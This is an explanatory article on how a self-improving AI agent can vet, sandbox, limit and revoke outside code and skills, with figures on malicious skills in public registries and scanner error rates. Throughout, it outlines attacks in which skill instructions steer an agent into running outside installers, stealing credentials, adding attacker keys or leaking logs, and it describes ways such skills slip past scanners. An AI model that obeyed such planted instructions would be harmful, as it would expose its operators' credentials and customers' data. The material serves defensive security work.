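# Accepting outside code in a self-improving AI system: vetting, minimal access, earned trust and revocation

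## What it means for a self-improving system to accept outside code

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, tools or instructions and then works with the changed version. In many current systems, the AI model stays the same and the system rewrites its harness, the software that turns the model's requests into actions on a computer and returns the results. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, count configuration and written instructions as part of the harness, so a system can change itself by editing English text.

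A self-improving system can use programs published by strangers, which is often quicker than writing its own. An outside program is any code, or any set of instructions that an AI will follow, that comes from someone other than the system and its operator. The gate is the part of the system that decides whether to let an outside program in and what the program may access afterwards.

Suppose a company runs an agent (a language model that acts on a computer over many steps) to maintain its software. The agent can read and change the source code, run commands on the company's servers, use the network, and publish releases with a credential from the company. It also rewrites its own tools when they are slow or clumsy. One day it finds a program that summarises log files, the running records that software keeps of its requests and errors. The agent reads a lot of logs, so the program would help,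 but nobody at the company knows its author. Should the gate let the program in, and with access to what?

### How an added program changes the system

Researchers have built several agents that modify themselves. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists Gödel Agent, which modifies its own logic while it runs, DGM and SICA, which rewrite their own code bases, and Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only a command line and writes new tools as it works. The same paper has a compact notation for one run of such an agent:

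$$\tau = \mathcal{A}_{K}(M, H_t, x)$$

Here $M$ is the frozen model, $x$ is the task, and $H_t$ is the harness after $t$ rounds of changes. $H_t$ holds all the source code that runs the agent, including its tools and system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads first), along with notes on the changes so far. $K$ is a fixed layer that calls the model, executes commands and records the run, $\tau$.

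When a self-improving agent adds an outside program to its harness, the program becomes part of $H_{t+1}$. Every later run can then depend on it, including the run in which the agent writes $H_{t+2}$. The program may well help to write the next version of the system, unlike a library that a programmer adds to a payroll system. For example, if the program summarises logs and leaves out a certain class of error, the agent will not see those errors when it decides which of its own tools to repair.

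Li (2026) reaches a similar view in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, from a survey of 124 papers on skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Li treats an agent's collection of skills as part of its state, and each change to the collection as a learning step. On that view, when an agent installs a stranger's skill, the stranger has written what the agent learns.

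*Skills System*, by the AI developer Nous Research, describes how the company's agent, Hermes, can install skills from public registries, including one that offers instructions for operating particular websites, such as Airbnb. Without the Airbnb skill, Hermes must work out the site by trial and error in its browser. Once the user installs the skill, its name and description join a list that Hermes can consult in new sessions. When a task matches, Hermes loads the full instructions, then any reference files it needs. Installing the skill doesn't change the model or the browser, but it gives Hermes a procedure for searching listings.

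Hermes also writes skills. Its system prompt includes an instruction to save any non-trivial workflow it has worked out, and a background review can add or change skills after a turn. These changes need no approval unless the user turns on a setting to review them first. Hermes keeps its own skills in the same directory as strangers' skills, and it can edit or delete any of them. So a stranger's skill may be half the agent's work a few months later. Hermes's updater will then skip that skill unless the user forces the update, because its content no longer matches the hash (a digital fingerprint) that Hermes recorded at installation.

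### Code, instructions and packages of both

The log summariser could be ordinary code, a script that opens each file, counts the errors and prints a table. Programmers can examine it with compilers, type checkers and test suites, and it does the same work whichever model calls it.

It could equally be a page of English that tells the agent which lines to look for and how to group them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a tool, which is an implementation the agent can call, from a skill, which describes a procedure. The model reads the page and decides what to do, but nothing executes the page directly. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) points out that no compiler or type checker verifies even the decision to load it. Unclear instructions can produce wrong work without any error message. Instructions can also lead the agent to do anything it is able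 to do. An instruction to send the summary to an outside address may have the same effect as a line of code that sends it.

Many outside programs combine code and instructions. Plugins often take this form, and so do skills in the format that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2025. Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which has a name and description in its header and instructions in its body. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. In one of Anthropic's own skills, for building web pages, the first instruction is to run a script from the folder. A reviewer has to read both the instructions and the scripts to learn how the agent is told to use the scripts and what they do.

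The written part usually makes up most of a skill. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, sorted the contents of 84,200 skills by function and found mostly procedural guidance and background knowledge, with little on checking results or recovering from failure. Li's survey also covers a more unusual kind of skill, the learned adapter, which is a small set of extra model weights. A gate that works by reading can't check an adapter, because the weights contain no readable text.

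*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that curated skills raise agents' success rates, and defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that picks the actions, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which other programs call it. None of these parts specifies what the skill may access.

### What a program gets on installation

Outside code usually gets all the access the agent has. Installing a skill, for example, means copying a folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill then operates inside the agent's existing session, with the agent's command line, files, network connection and credentials. Copying the folder creates no new privileges, but it lets the skill direct how the agent uses the ones it already has.

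This is ambient authority, the access a program has merely because of who runs it. Traditional desktop computers work this way. A game can open its player's tax returns because the operating system checks only whose account the game runs under. An agent makes this worse because it runs as a single process, and the operating system cannot distinguish a command prompted by the company's request from one prompted by a paragraph in a stranger's file. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone else can steer into misusing its legitimate access. If the log summariser were installed in the ordinary way, the company's agent could become one, with access to both the source code and the release credential.

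Pandey and colleagues note that in at least one major agent, the tools listed in the skill format's "allowed-tools" field run without asking the user for confirmation, and every other tool remains available. The field therefore loosens control, although it looks like a list of permissions. In Hermes, a skill may also declare that it needs a certain key, and once the user has supplied this credential, Hermes passes it into the environments where the agent runs code.

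Pandey and colleagues used a language model to infer what 6,309 skills from two marketplaces could do, based on the skills' files. Half could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials. The sample deliberately excludes the most popular skills and the unused ones, so these are not rates for whole marketplaces. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found evidence of privileged actions in 85% of the skills they could read on ClawHub, the OpenClaw agent's registry.

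Neither study's figure is a count of malicious programs. Some skills in public marketplaces are malicious, but a legitimate log summariser also has to read files. The problem is that ambient authority also gives it the release credential, which it does not need.

### Least privilege, capabilities and the trusted base

The standard answer is that a program should have only the access its job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set this out as the principle of least privilege. Under it, the log summariser should be able to read the log directory and nothing else.

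Capabilities are one way to enforce the principle. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits stated operations on it; Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls it "an unforgeable ticket". A read-only handle on a log file is a capability if the operating system keeps it in a table that the program cannot edit. A file path is not, because any program can write one out. A program's grant consists of the capabilities it holds and the limits on its use of resources such as running time and memory.

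Their glossary also defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release them. This fits the log summariser closely, because logs can contain customers' addresses and sometimes passwords. The summariser can leak this information only if it can both read the logs and send data elsewhere, for example over a network, so the gate has to assess the grant as a whole.

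All this suits code better than instructions. A script can run as a separate process with its own handles from the operating system, whereas the agent carries out written instructions with the agent's own access. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity that receives authorizations and can be held accountable. Least privilege can apply to a skill only if the harness treats the skill as a principal separate from the agent, for instance by having a restricted copy of the agent follow the skill's instructions.

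The trusted base is the code and people that must behave correctly for the gate's guarantees to hold. It includes the operating-system code that protects the table of handles, because "read-only" would mean nothing if the summariser could edit that table. It also includes an employee who approves the summariser. Ordinary programs do not normally rewrite their trusted base, but a self-improving system might. The fixed layer $K$ in the equation above is one response, since the agent changes only $H$. Hermes separates the two less cleanly, keeping its installation record, quarantine folder and audit log in a subfolder of the directory where the agent writes its own skills.

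### From offer to removal

A gate built on these ideas would handle the log summariser in stages. Someone offers the program, or the agent finds it in a registry. The gate vets it by checking its origin, content and behaviour before giving it any real access. If it passes, the gate admits it with a small grant, which lets it read one log directory and run for a minute without network access. The grant may be a lease, which expires unless the gate renews it.

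If the summariser then does well for some weeks, the gate can promote it to a higher tier of access, which might include the logs of a second service. If it tries to open a file outside its directory, the gate can demote it. When the summariser is finally removed, the gate revokes its remaining access, and somebody has to deal with what it leaves behind, including any summariser code the agent has copied into its own tools.

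Hermes covers part of this path. It downloads a skill into quarantine, scans it, and records its source, its hash and the findings. A verdict of "dangerous" blocks installation even when the user tries to force it. The user can later rescan all installed registry skills or uninstall one. But a skill's trust level depends on where the skill comes from, and it determines how strict the installation policy is. A skill from an unknown author does not earn a higher level by behaving well.

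Programs also change after a system accepts them. Huang and colleagues collected 750,898 changes to the 84,200 skills in their dataset, about nine per skill, though they included only skills with more than three changes. An approval therefore covers only one exact version. Hermes follows this rule for skills that arrive inside a code repository, scanning them again whenever their content changes.

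The system's own changes need some of the same scrutiny. Treude and Baltes had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review finished sessions and propose changes to its harness. Of 43 proposals about linting (automatic checks for errors and style in code), 18 recommended a practice regardless of what had happened in the session. Treude and Baltes conclude that a self-changing harness needs a way to tell whether a change helps on later tasks, and a way to revise or remove it if it does not.

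### How many programs are on offer

Pandey and colleagues bring together three early counts of public skills. One marketplace had 15,082 in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. A wider count, covering three distribution platforms and the code-hosting site GitHub, had reached 238,180 by March 2026. Later counts are much larger. The newest is from Vercel, a cloud company that runs the skills.sh registry, and *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026) gives its main figures.

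| Date | Scope of the count | Skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | One marketplace | 15,082 | Pandey and colleagues |
| January 2026 | The same marketplace | 73,193 | Pandey and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Three platforms and GitHub, unique skills | 238,180 | Pandey and colleagues |
| April 2026 | GitHub repositories with some stars and recent activity | 296,051 | Huang and colleagues |
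| July 2026 | Public GitHub repositories within reach of code search | 3,797,117 files, 1,877,981 of them distinct | Destefanis and colleagues |
| October 2026 | The skills.sh registry | 1 million | *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* |

The rows do not form a single growth curve, because the studies counted differently. Huang and colleagues left out obscure and inactive repositories, while Destefanis and colleagues took every file they could retrieve, and about half of those were exact copies of another file. The search method also matters a good deal, since GitHub's own search tool had estimated about 349,000 matches, less than a tenth of what they eventually found. Even so, single registries have grown fast. Vercel's earlier post *Skills Night* put skills.sh at just over 69,000, and Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's visible stock nearly doubled in 91 days.

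Part of the reason, according to Vercel, is that far more people can describe a job than program a computer to do it. Large companies have joined in too. *@skills* (2026) records official collections of 138 skills from Amazon's cloud division and 92 from Google.

One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 156 years to read every distinct file in the July count, at ten minutes each. The top 375 skills on skills.sh account for 62% of installs, and one person could read those in under two working weeks. But the stranger's log summariser is probably not among them. Nearly half the skills on skills.sh have exactly one install, and 78% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang studied have no stars and no comments, so the gate will often have no reputation to use.

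## Vetting a program before it gets any access

When a stranger offers the log summariser, the gate can often check little more than the folder itself, and some folders in public registries are malicious.

### Malicious skills in public registries

The best-known attack is ClawHavoc, a campaign discovered on ClawHub in February 2026. Attackers published hundreds of skills that looked like ordinary utilities. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the security firm Koi Research audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count that later rose to 824. Some of the malicious skills got users to run an installer. Others stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The attacks have continued. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a November report from the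 security company Acronis.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical trap. A skill for analysing lost Bitcoin includes instructions for the user to download a supposedly required helper utility from an outside page and run it. The harmful program is on that page, so a search of the skill's own scripts won't find it.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 12%. The higher figure is implied by Koi's audit. The lower comes from an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, who examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. They used static analysis to pick out suspicious skills, ran those in isolation, and then had two researchers review them, so their figure leaves out any malicious skills that the static analysis missed. But it may also include some skills that aren't malicious, because when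 Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 by hand, they judged only 95 to be clearly malicious.

Vulnerable skills are far more common than malicious ones. Another study that Yang and colleagues cite found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and the author may have introduced it by accident. The gate has to guard against both kinds of skill, but most scanners and most of the figures below concern malicious ones.

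### The admission process in AgenticOS

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, describe an operating system for AI agents with an unusually complete admission process. It is a conceptual design, and they report no measurements of it. The log summariser would go through six steps:

1. **Development.** Someone writes the summariser, a draft manifest and some test cases in an environment with little access to anything valuable. The author may be an agent.
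2. **Declaration.** The manifest lists the summariser's inputs, outputs, network destinations, tools and use of AI models, and any actions that need a person's confirmation.
3. **Static analysis.** A builder called Weaver examines the code for forbidden operations, undeclared effects on the outside world, and forbidden flows of data.
4. **Testing and proof.** The author supplies unit tests, examples of the summariser's behaviour, and a proof that the code matches its declared purpose, or equivalent material for an auditor.
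5. **Signature and registration.** The system signs the approved summariser and adds it to its library.
6. **Use.** Agents can call the summariser only through their own manifests and capability tokens.

Weaver also builds the environment a program runs in, and includes only the operations listed in the manifest. If the summariser's manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment contains no function for reaching it, so a network call in the code would make the build fail.

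Suppose instead that the author declares network access "to fetch updates". The code now matches the manifest, so Weaver has to check whether log data could flow into a network request. AgenticOS labels data by its source, and the operator's policy specifies where data with each label may go. The policy might forbid data labeled "customer logs" from leaving the company.

The design assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. That assumption fails if the gate accepts an outsider's draft without review. Someone at the company has to decide, for example, whether a log summariser should have network access at all.

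### Origin and signature

The easiest check is on where the program came from. The gate can check the publisher's account, including its age and the other programs it has published, and verify a digital signature. To sign a program, the publisher combines the program's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file.

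Checking a signature can show that someone altered a file on the way, or that a stranger's program is using a well-known company's name, but not whether the signer is honest. If an unknown author validly signs the log summariser, the gate can conclude only that a later version signed with the same key probably comes from the same author. AgenticOS signs a program at the end of vetting, so that signature records the gate's approval.

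Public registries have done little to check where code comes from. According to the security company Snyk, publishing on ClawHub in early 2026 required a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, with no code signing or security review. By the end of May, ClawHub scanned each skill, evaluated the results and wrote a summary card, but Koc and colleagues list code signing only as a proposal.

### Declared permissions

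Next the gate can compare what the program asks for with what it is willing to give. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, write the rule as

$$\mathcal{T}_s \subseteq \mathcal{T}_{\text{permitted}}$$

where $\mathcal{T}_s$ is the set of tools that skill $s$ declares and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{permitted}}$ is the set that the current context allows. If the gate permits only reading the log directory, a summariser that also declares a network tool fails the test. The comparison takes almost no time and needs no judgement about the author.

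But it depends on honest and complete declarations, and skill authors rarely make any. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, first in the fields where an author can declare them and then in the text. Only 450 of the 153,986 signs they found came from declarations.

Even a real mismatch between a skill's declared and actual behaviour is weak evidence of malice. Yang and colleagues examined 345 findings in which a scanner had wrongly flagged an honest skill over an apparent mismatch. In 43% of them the mismatch was real, for instance because the skill's author had exaggerated what it could do or asked for too much access. In another 18% the author hadn't filled in the permission fields. Declarations are much more useful when the harness enforces them, because a summariser that didn't declare network access then can't use the network.

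### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The simplest scanners search for patterns, such as a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it. Others trace data through the code to see whether, for example, a password read on one line reaches a network request on another. Static analysis is fast; the four static scanners that Yang and colleagues timed averaged between 0.05 and 25 seconds per skill.

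Static analysis catches attacks that match a known pattern. One malicious weather skill adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught it with a rule that Cisco's Skill Scanner lacks, and Cisco's scanner missed it. Gaps in the rules caused 1,120 of the 1,935 misses by static scanners in one study. Another 482 happened because the attack was written in English rather than code. On one dataset of attacks written mostly as instructions, Cisco's static rules caught 7.5% of malicious skills and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%.

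The same rules also flag legitimate programs. Churchill (2026), *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, describes how the software firm Workloft ran SkillSpector's static rules on its own agents' skills. SkillSpector cleared 15 skills, advised caution on 23 and marked 15 "do not install". Almost all of the skills marked "do not install" were official plugins from the vendors of tools Workloft uses every day, including a skill for creating skills. One was flagged for prompt injection, text that tries to take over an AI's behaviour. The flagged line warned the agent about this attack and quoted an example. Churchill concluded that people should run a scanner on everything new but never let it block installations by itself.

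Adjusting a scanner's rules to miss fewer malicious skills often makes it block more honest ones, and vice versa. In Yang and colleagues' tests, blocking every skill that matched one scanner's rule about undeclared network access would have stopped 48% of malicious skills and 29% of honest ones.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

Better rules would correct some of these errors, but no set of rules could correct them all. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs in a general-purpose language have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

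The argument is short in the case of leaking data. Suppose someone had a perfect leak checker. Take any program $P$ and any input $x$, and write a new program $Q$ that runs $P$ on $x$ inside a closed simulation from which nothing can escape. If $P$ ever finishes, $Q$ sends a log file to an outside address. Then

$$Q \text{ leaks} \iff P \text{ finishes on } x$$

so running the leak checker on $Q$ would reveal whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for every program and input. The perfect leak checker therefore can't exist.

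The theorem applies only to a checker that always gives an answer, is always right, and handles every program in a general-purpose language. A gate can give up any one of these properties. For example, it can reject every program that it can't show to be safe, including some that are harmless. AgenticOS does this for programs in ordinary languages, rejecting any call that its analysis doesn't recognise. A compiler's type checker likewise rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

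A gate can also require programs to be written in a restricted language. For high-risk agents, AgenticOS can require a language whose only operations are those in the manifest. If that language has no instruction for sending data, no program written in it can send data, so nobody needs to predict whether one will.

It also helps to ask narrow questions. A scanner can always determine whether the summariser's code contains a call to a certain network library, because that depends only on the code's text. Running the summariser on one log file for a minute shows whether it sends anything in that time. The result may not hold for other files, and there are more than $10^{240}$ possible files of just 100 bytes.

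None of this helps much with vetting skills written in English, because their effect depends on how a model interprets them. Badhe and colleagues compare ways to extend an agent and rate fixed workflows and tools with formal interfaces as verifiable before use, but skills as only partly verifiable.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee described another way around the problem, in which the supplier proves that the program is safe and the host checks the proof. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that picks out the network traffic an application wants. The filter ran fastest inside the operating system's kernel, where a bad one could corrupt the whole machine.

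The kernel publishes a policy, for instance that a filter may access only the packet and a small working area of memory. The supplier uses a theorem prover to show that the filter's machine code obeys the policy, and attaches the proof. The kernel checks each step of the proof against the code. If the proof holds, the filter can run at full speed without further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered filter still obeys the policy.

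This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the supplier has to find it. The host doesn't need to trust the supplier or the theorem prover, only the proof checker, the policy, and the system that runs the code. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, since the host doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe. It refuses any program that arrives without a proof, even a safe one.

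The hard part is writing the policy. It is easy to state formally that a program "reads only files in the log directory", but much harder to state that it "summarises the logs faithfully". A summariser that always omitted one class of error could still carry a valid proof that it reads only files in that directory. AgenticOS calls for a machine-checkable proof that a program's code matches its manifest, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the whole path from manifest to behaviour remains difficult.

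### Review by a language model

A language model can read the English parts of a skill as well as the code. In February 2026, VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, began using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to review OpenClaw skills (VirusTotal, 2026). The model starts with SKILL.md, follows its references to scripts and other files, and summarises what the skill does, including whether it downloads and runs outside code or contains instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour.

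A language model catches much more than fixed rules do. When Yang and colleagues turned on the language-model stage in Cisco's scanner, the share of malicious skills it caught rose from 36% to between 88% and 95%, depending on the model. The false-alarm rate also rose, from 12% to between 17% and 18%, because the scanner lets the model add warnings but not remove any.

In the remaining misses, the model often finds the attack but the scanner lets the skill through anyway. This happened in 151 of the 177 misses by skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review. In 92 of those, the model dismissed malicious instructions because the folder held no code to carry them out. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses. In one case it treated the text of SKILL.md as trusted instructions, although the person under suspicion had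 written it.

Long instructions can also cause a model to miss an attack. In 39 of the cases where Cisco's scanner found no sign of the attack, the scanner had not sent the instructions to the model because they were too long.

False alarms mostly come from actions that look bad out of context. Yang and colleagues traced 36% of the findings behind false alarms, across all the scanners, to skills that read credentials or local settings. One scanner blocked a legitimate skill that makes phone calls for its user because the skill sent its key to the service that had issued it.

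Clearer instructions to the model can fix part of this. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address the errors they had found, then tested it on 300 fresh skills, half of them malicious. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9, and misses fell from 11 to 6. On a benchmark they hadn't used before, GPT-5.4 with the new prompt still missed 32 of 154 malicious skills, and the two other models missed more.

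A model's verdict can also change between readings. The team ran each scanner three times with the same model and settings. On one set of real skills from public registries, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57% and AI-Infra-Guard on 64%, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. If authors can resubmit rejected skills, a malicious one with a 30% chance of passing each review has a 76% chance of passing at least one of four, so the gate should record each rejection and apply it to later submissions of the same file.

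### Trial runs in a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, so the gate can test the program without risking anything real. For the log summariser, the sandbox might contain invented logs and a fake release credential. If the summariser opens the credential file, the test has revealed behaviour that the program's description would not have.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a vetting system built around such runs. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 spends up to five minutes trying out each skill with harmless dummy inputs. The sandbox records system calls, network traffic and file changes. When a skill's instructions include a dangerous step, the agent skips it and notes what it was.

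The system then scores each suspicious pattern from 0 to 100. The score depends on how severe the behaviour is and how good the evidence is, so an action that the sandbox observed counts for more than one the skill merely describes. The scores combine as

$$S = \min\Big(100,\; e_k + 0.1\sum_{i \neq k} e_i + B\Big)$$

where $e_k$ is the highest score, the other $e_i$ are the remaining scores, and $B$ is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a skill has one pattern that scores 85 and another that scores 49, with a bonus of 5. The total is 85 + 4.9 + 5 = 94.9. The formula keeps a pile of weak hints from outweighing one serious finding. Its constants are the team's own choices, and they didn't test how much the results depend on them.

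A language model makes the final decision. Truong-Le and colleagues gave it different combinations of evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 honest skills:

| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Honest skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 26 | 21 |
| Files and static analysis | 52 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox run | 17 | 5 |
| Files, static analysis and sandbox run | 12 | 5 |

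The sandbox run helped most. Static analysis alone made the model too reluctant to call anything malicious, and it missed twice as many malicious skills as before.

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a clean trial run doesn't establish that a skill is harmless. A program may do no harm until a certain date or until it receives a real customer's data. In this system the agent also chooses which parts of the skill to try, so a second run might turn up something different.

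Many self-improving systems already test new skills before keeping them, but mostly for usefulness. Among the systems that Badhe and colleagues survey, Voyager (an agent that plays Minecraft) uses unit tests, AutoSkill asks a language model to judge, and Skill0 does no check. A log summariser that steals credentials could pass every unit test for summarising logs.

### A waiting period

The gate can also hold a new program for a while so that other people have time to discover its problems. If someone exposes half of the remaining malicious programs each week, a fraction $2^{-t/7}$ of the original group is still undetected after $t$ days. A two-week wait would keep out three quarters of the malicious programs that had passed every earlier check.

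That rate of discovery depends on people looking, so it might be realistic for a popular skill, but a program that nobody else uses can go months without anyone learning anything about it. Discovery also protects users only if the program is then removed. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 30 malicious skills that researchers documented in February 2026, some of which were still available when the report came out.

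ClawHub's one-week rule applied to the publisher's account. This is much weaker than a waiting period for the program itself, because an attacker can open accounts ahead of time. The wait should also restart with each new version. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials.

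### Human review

A person can often quickly resolve a question that a scanner can't. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library whose maintainers found that some of their scanner's rules repeatedly flagged ordinary behavior as data theft, such as a skill reading its own key and calling its own service. They now publish the scan results with a guide to interpreting them and ask readers to check each finding against the skill.

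Experts make mistakes and disagree too. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 supposedly malicious skills and overturned or downgraded 62 of the labels, although two researchers had already examined the skills and the logs of their behaviour. Some of the 62 were risky but well-meant, and others were too ambiguous to classify. Many people who install skills aren't experts, and they are often ordinary employees, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*.

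The larger problem is the workload for human reviewers. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to review the flagged skills. Human review is practical only if earlier stages leave few programs to review.

### Measured error rates

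Several groups have tested scanners on skills they had already labeled malicious or honest. An ideal scanner would score 100% in the third column below and 0% in the fourth. The table adds two benchmarks, *MalSkillBench* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which have similar names but different authors.

| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ClawHub's own static rules | 7.4% | 0% |
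| | skillscan-security, static rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| | Cisco, with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| | skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| | skill-vetter, with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| | Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, without a language model | 91% | 55% |
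| | Their own system, with sandbox runs | 85% | 8% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, without a language model | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| | Classifier based on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |

In the best results, scanners catch more than nine in ten malicious skills with few false alarms, but they may not do as well on a new registry. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in another. Part of the difference comes from the settings, since Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection. The choice of skills also matters. *MaliciousSkillBench* used skills from sources not used to train its classifier, and none of the methods it compared combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

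Attacks that researchers construct for a benchmark also tend to resemble one another. Yang and colleagues found that scanners usually did worse, and less consistently, on real skills from registries. Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners that ClawHub uses with two security specialists, who reviewed 180 real skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the specialists thought needed attention. Not all of those skills were malicious, so some of the misses were less serious.

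Vetting a program is rarely too expensive. In Yang and colleagues' tests, reviewing a skill with a language model cost between $0.0004 and $0.55 and took from about 20 seconds to four and a half minutes.

### What a good scanner leaves behind

Suppose strangers offer 10,000 programs, of which 1% are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious programs and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones, a slightly lower false-alarm rate than in skill-vetter's best result.

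| | Flagged | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged programs, or 15%, are malicious. Harmless programs are so numerous that wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more false alarms than there are malicious programs. Reviewers will mostly see harmless programs, and may start approving flagged programs without checking them carefully.

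The admitted programs look very safe individually, since about one in 940 is malicious. But a self-improving system keeps adding programs. If it installs 100 of them at random, the chance that at least one is malicious is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{9{,}415}\right)^{100} \approx 0.10$$

After 1,000 installations the chance is about 65%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of programs are malicious. If the true share were 12%, as in Koi's audit of ClawHub, a system with 100 programs that had passed the same scanner would have a 76% chance of containing a malicious one. At Liu's 0.16%, that chance would be 1.7%, but only about 3% of flagged programs would be malicious.

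### Adding a second scanner

Suppose the gate has a second scanner with the same error rates and rejects a program if either scanner flags it. If the scanners' errors are independent, both miss a given malicious program with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so 1 of the 100 gets through. False alarms nearly double, from 495 to 965.

If the scanners tend to miss the same programs, the benefit shrinks. Let $m$ be the chance that one scanner misses a malicious program and $\rho$ the correlation between the two scanners' misses. Then

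$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this comes to 0.055, so five or six in every 100 malicious programs get through. At $\rho = 1$ the second scanner catches nothing new and may still add false alarms.

| Arrangement | Malicious programs admitted | Honest programs flagged | Chance of a malicious one in 100 installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 100 | 0 | 63% |
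| One scanner | 10 | 495 | 10% |
| Either may reject, errors independent | 1 | 965 | 1.1% |
| Either may reject, errors correlated at 0.5 | 5.5 | 730 | 5.8% |
| Either may reject, same misses, separate false alarms | 10 | 965 | 10.6% |
| Both must flag to reject, errors independent | 19 | 25 | 17.5% |

Scanners often disagree about which skills are dangerous. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a set of static rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern with five scanners on the skills.sh registry, where 19% of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner but only 33 skills were flagged by all five. Scanners also disagree about what the danger is. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) found that about four fifths of the specific risks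 reported in a skill were reported by only one scanner.

Low overlap doesn't prove the errors are independent, because many of those flags are false alarms and the scanners examine different things. ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 of the skills. Of these, VirusTotal, which is good at recognising harmful code, had flagged 150, and SkillSpector, which concentrates on instructions and permissions, had flagged 14. The comparison is a little circular, since a language model produced the final verdicts partly from the scanners' results. Still, it suggests choosing a second scanner that examines what the first doesn't. If 50 of 100 malicious programs attack through code and 50 through instructions, and each of two scanners catches 90% of a different kind and none of the other, either scanner alone would miss 55 programs and the two together would miss 10.

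Some attacks get past every scanner that examines one skill at a time. Yang and colleagues cite research in which attackers spread harmful behaviour over several skills, each of which passes on its own. A scanner can look for suspicious combinations, but honest skills also form many of these. The scan of the *Scientific Agent Skills* library raised 449 findings about groups of skills. In one of them, nearly every skill that reads data counted as part of a possible chain for passing it on.

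## Granting a program only the access it needs

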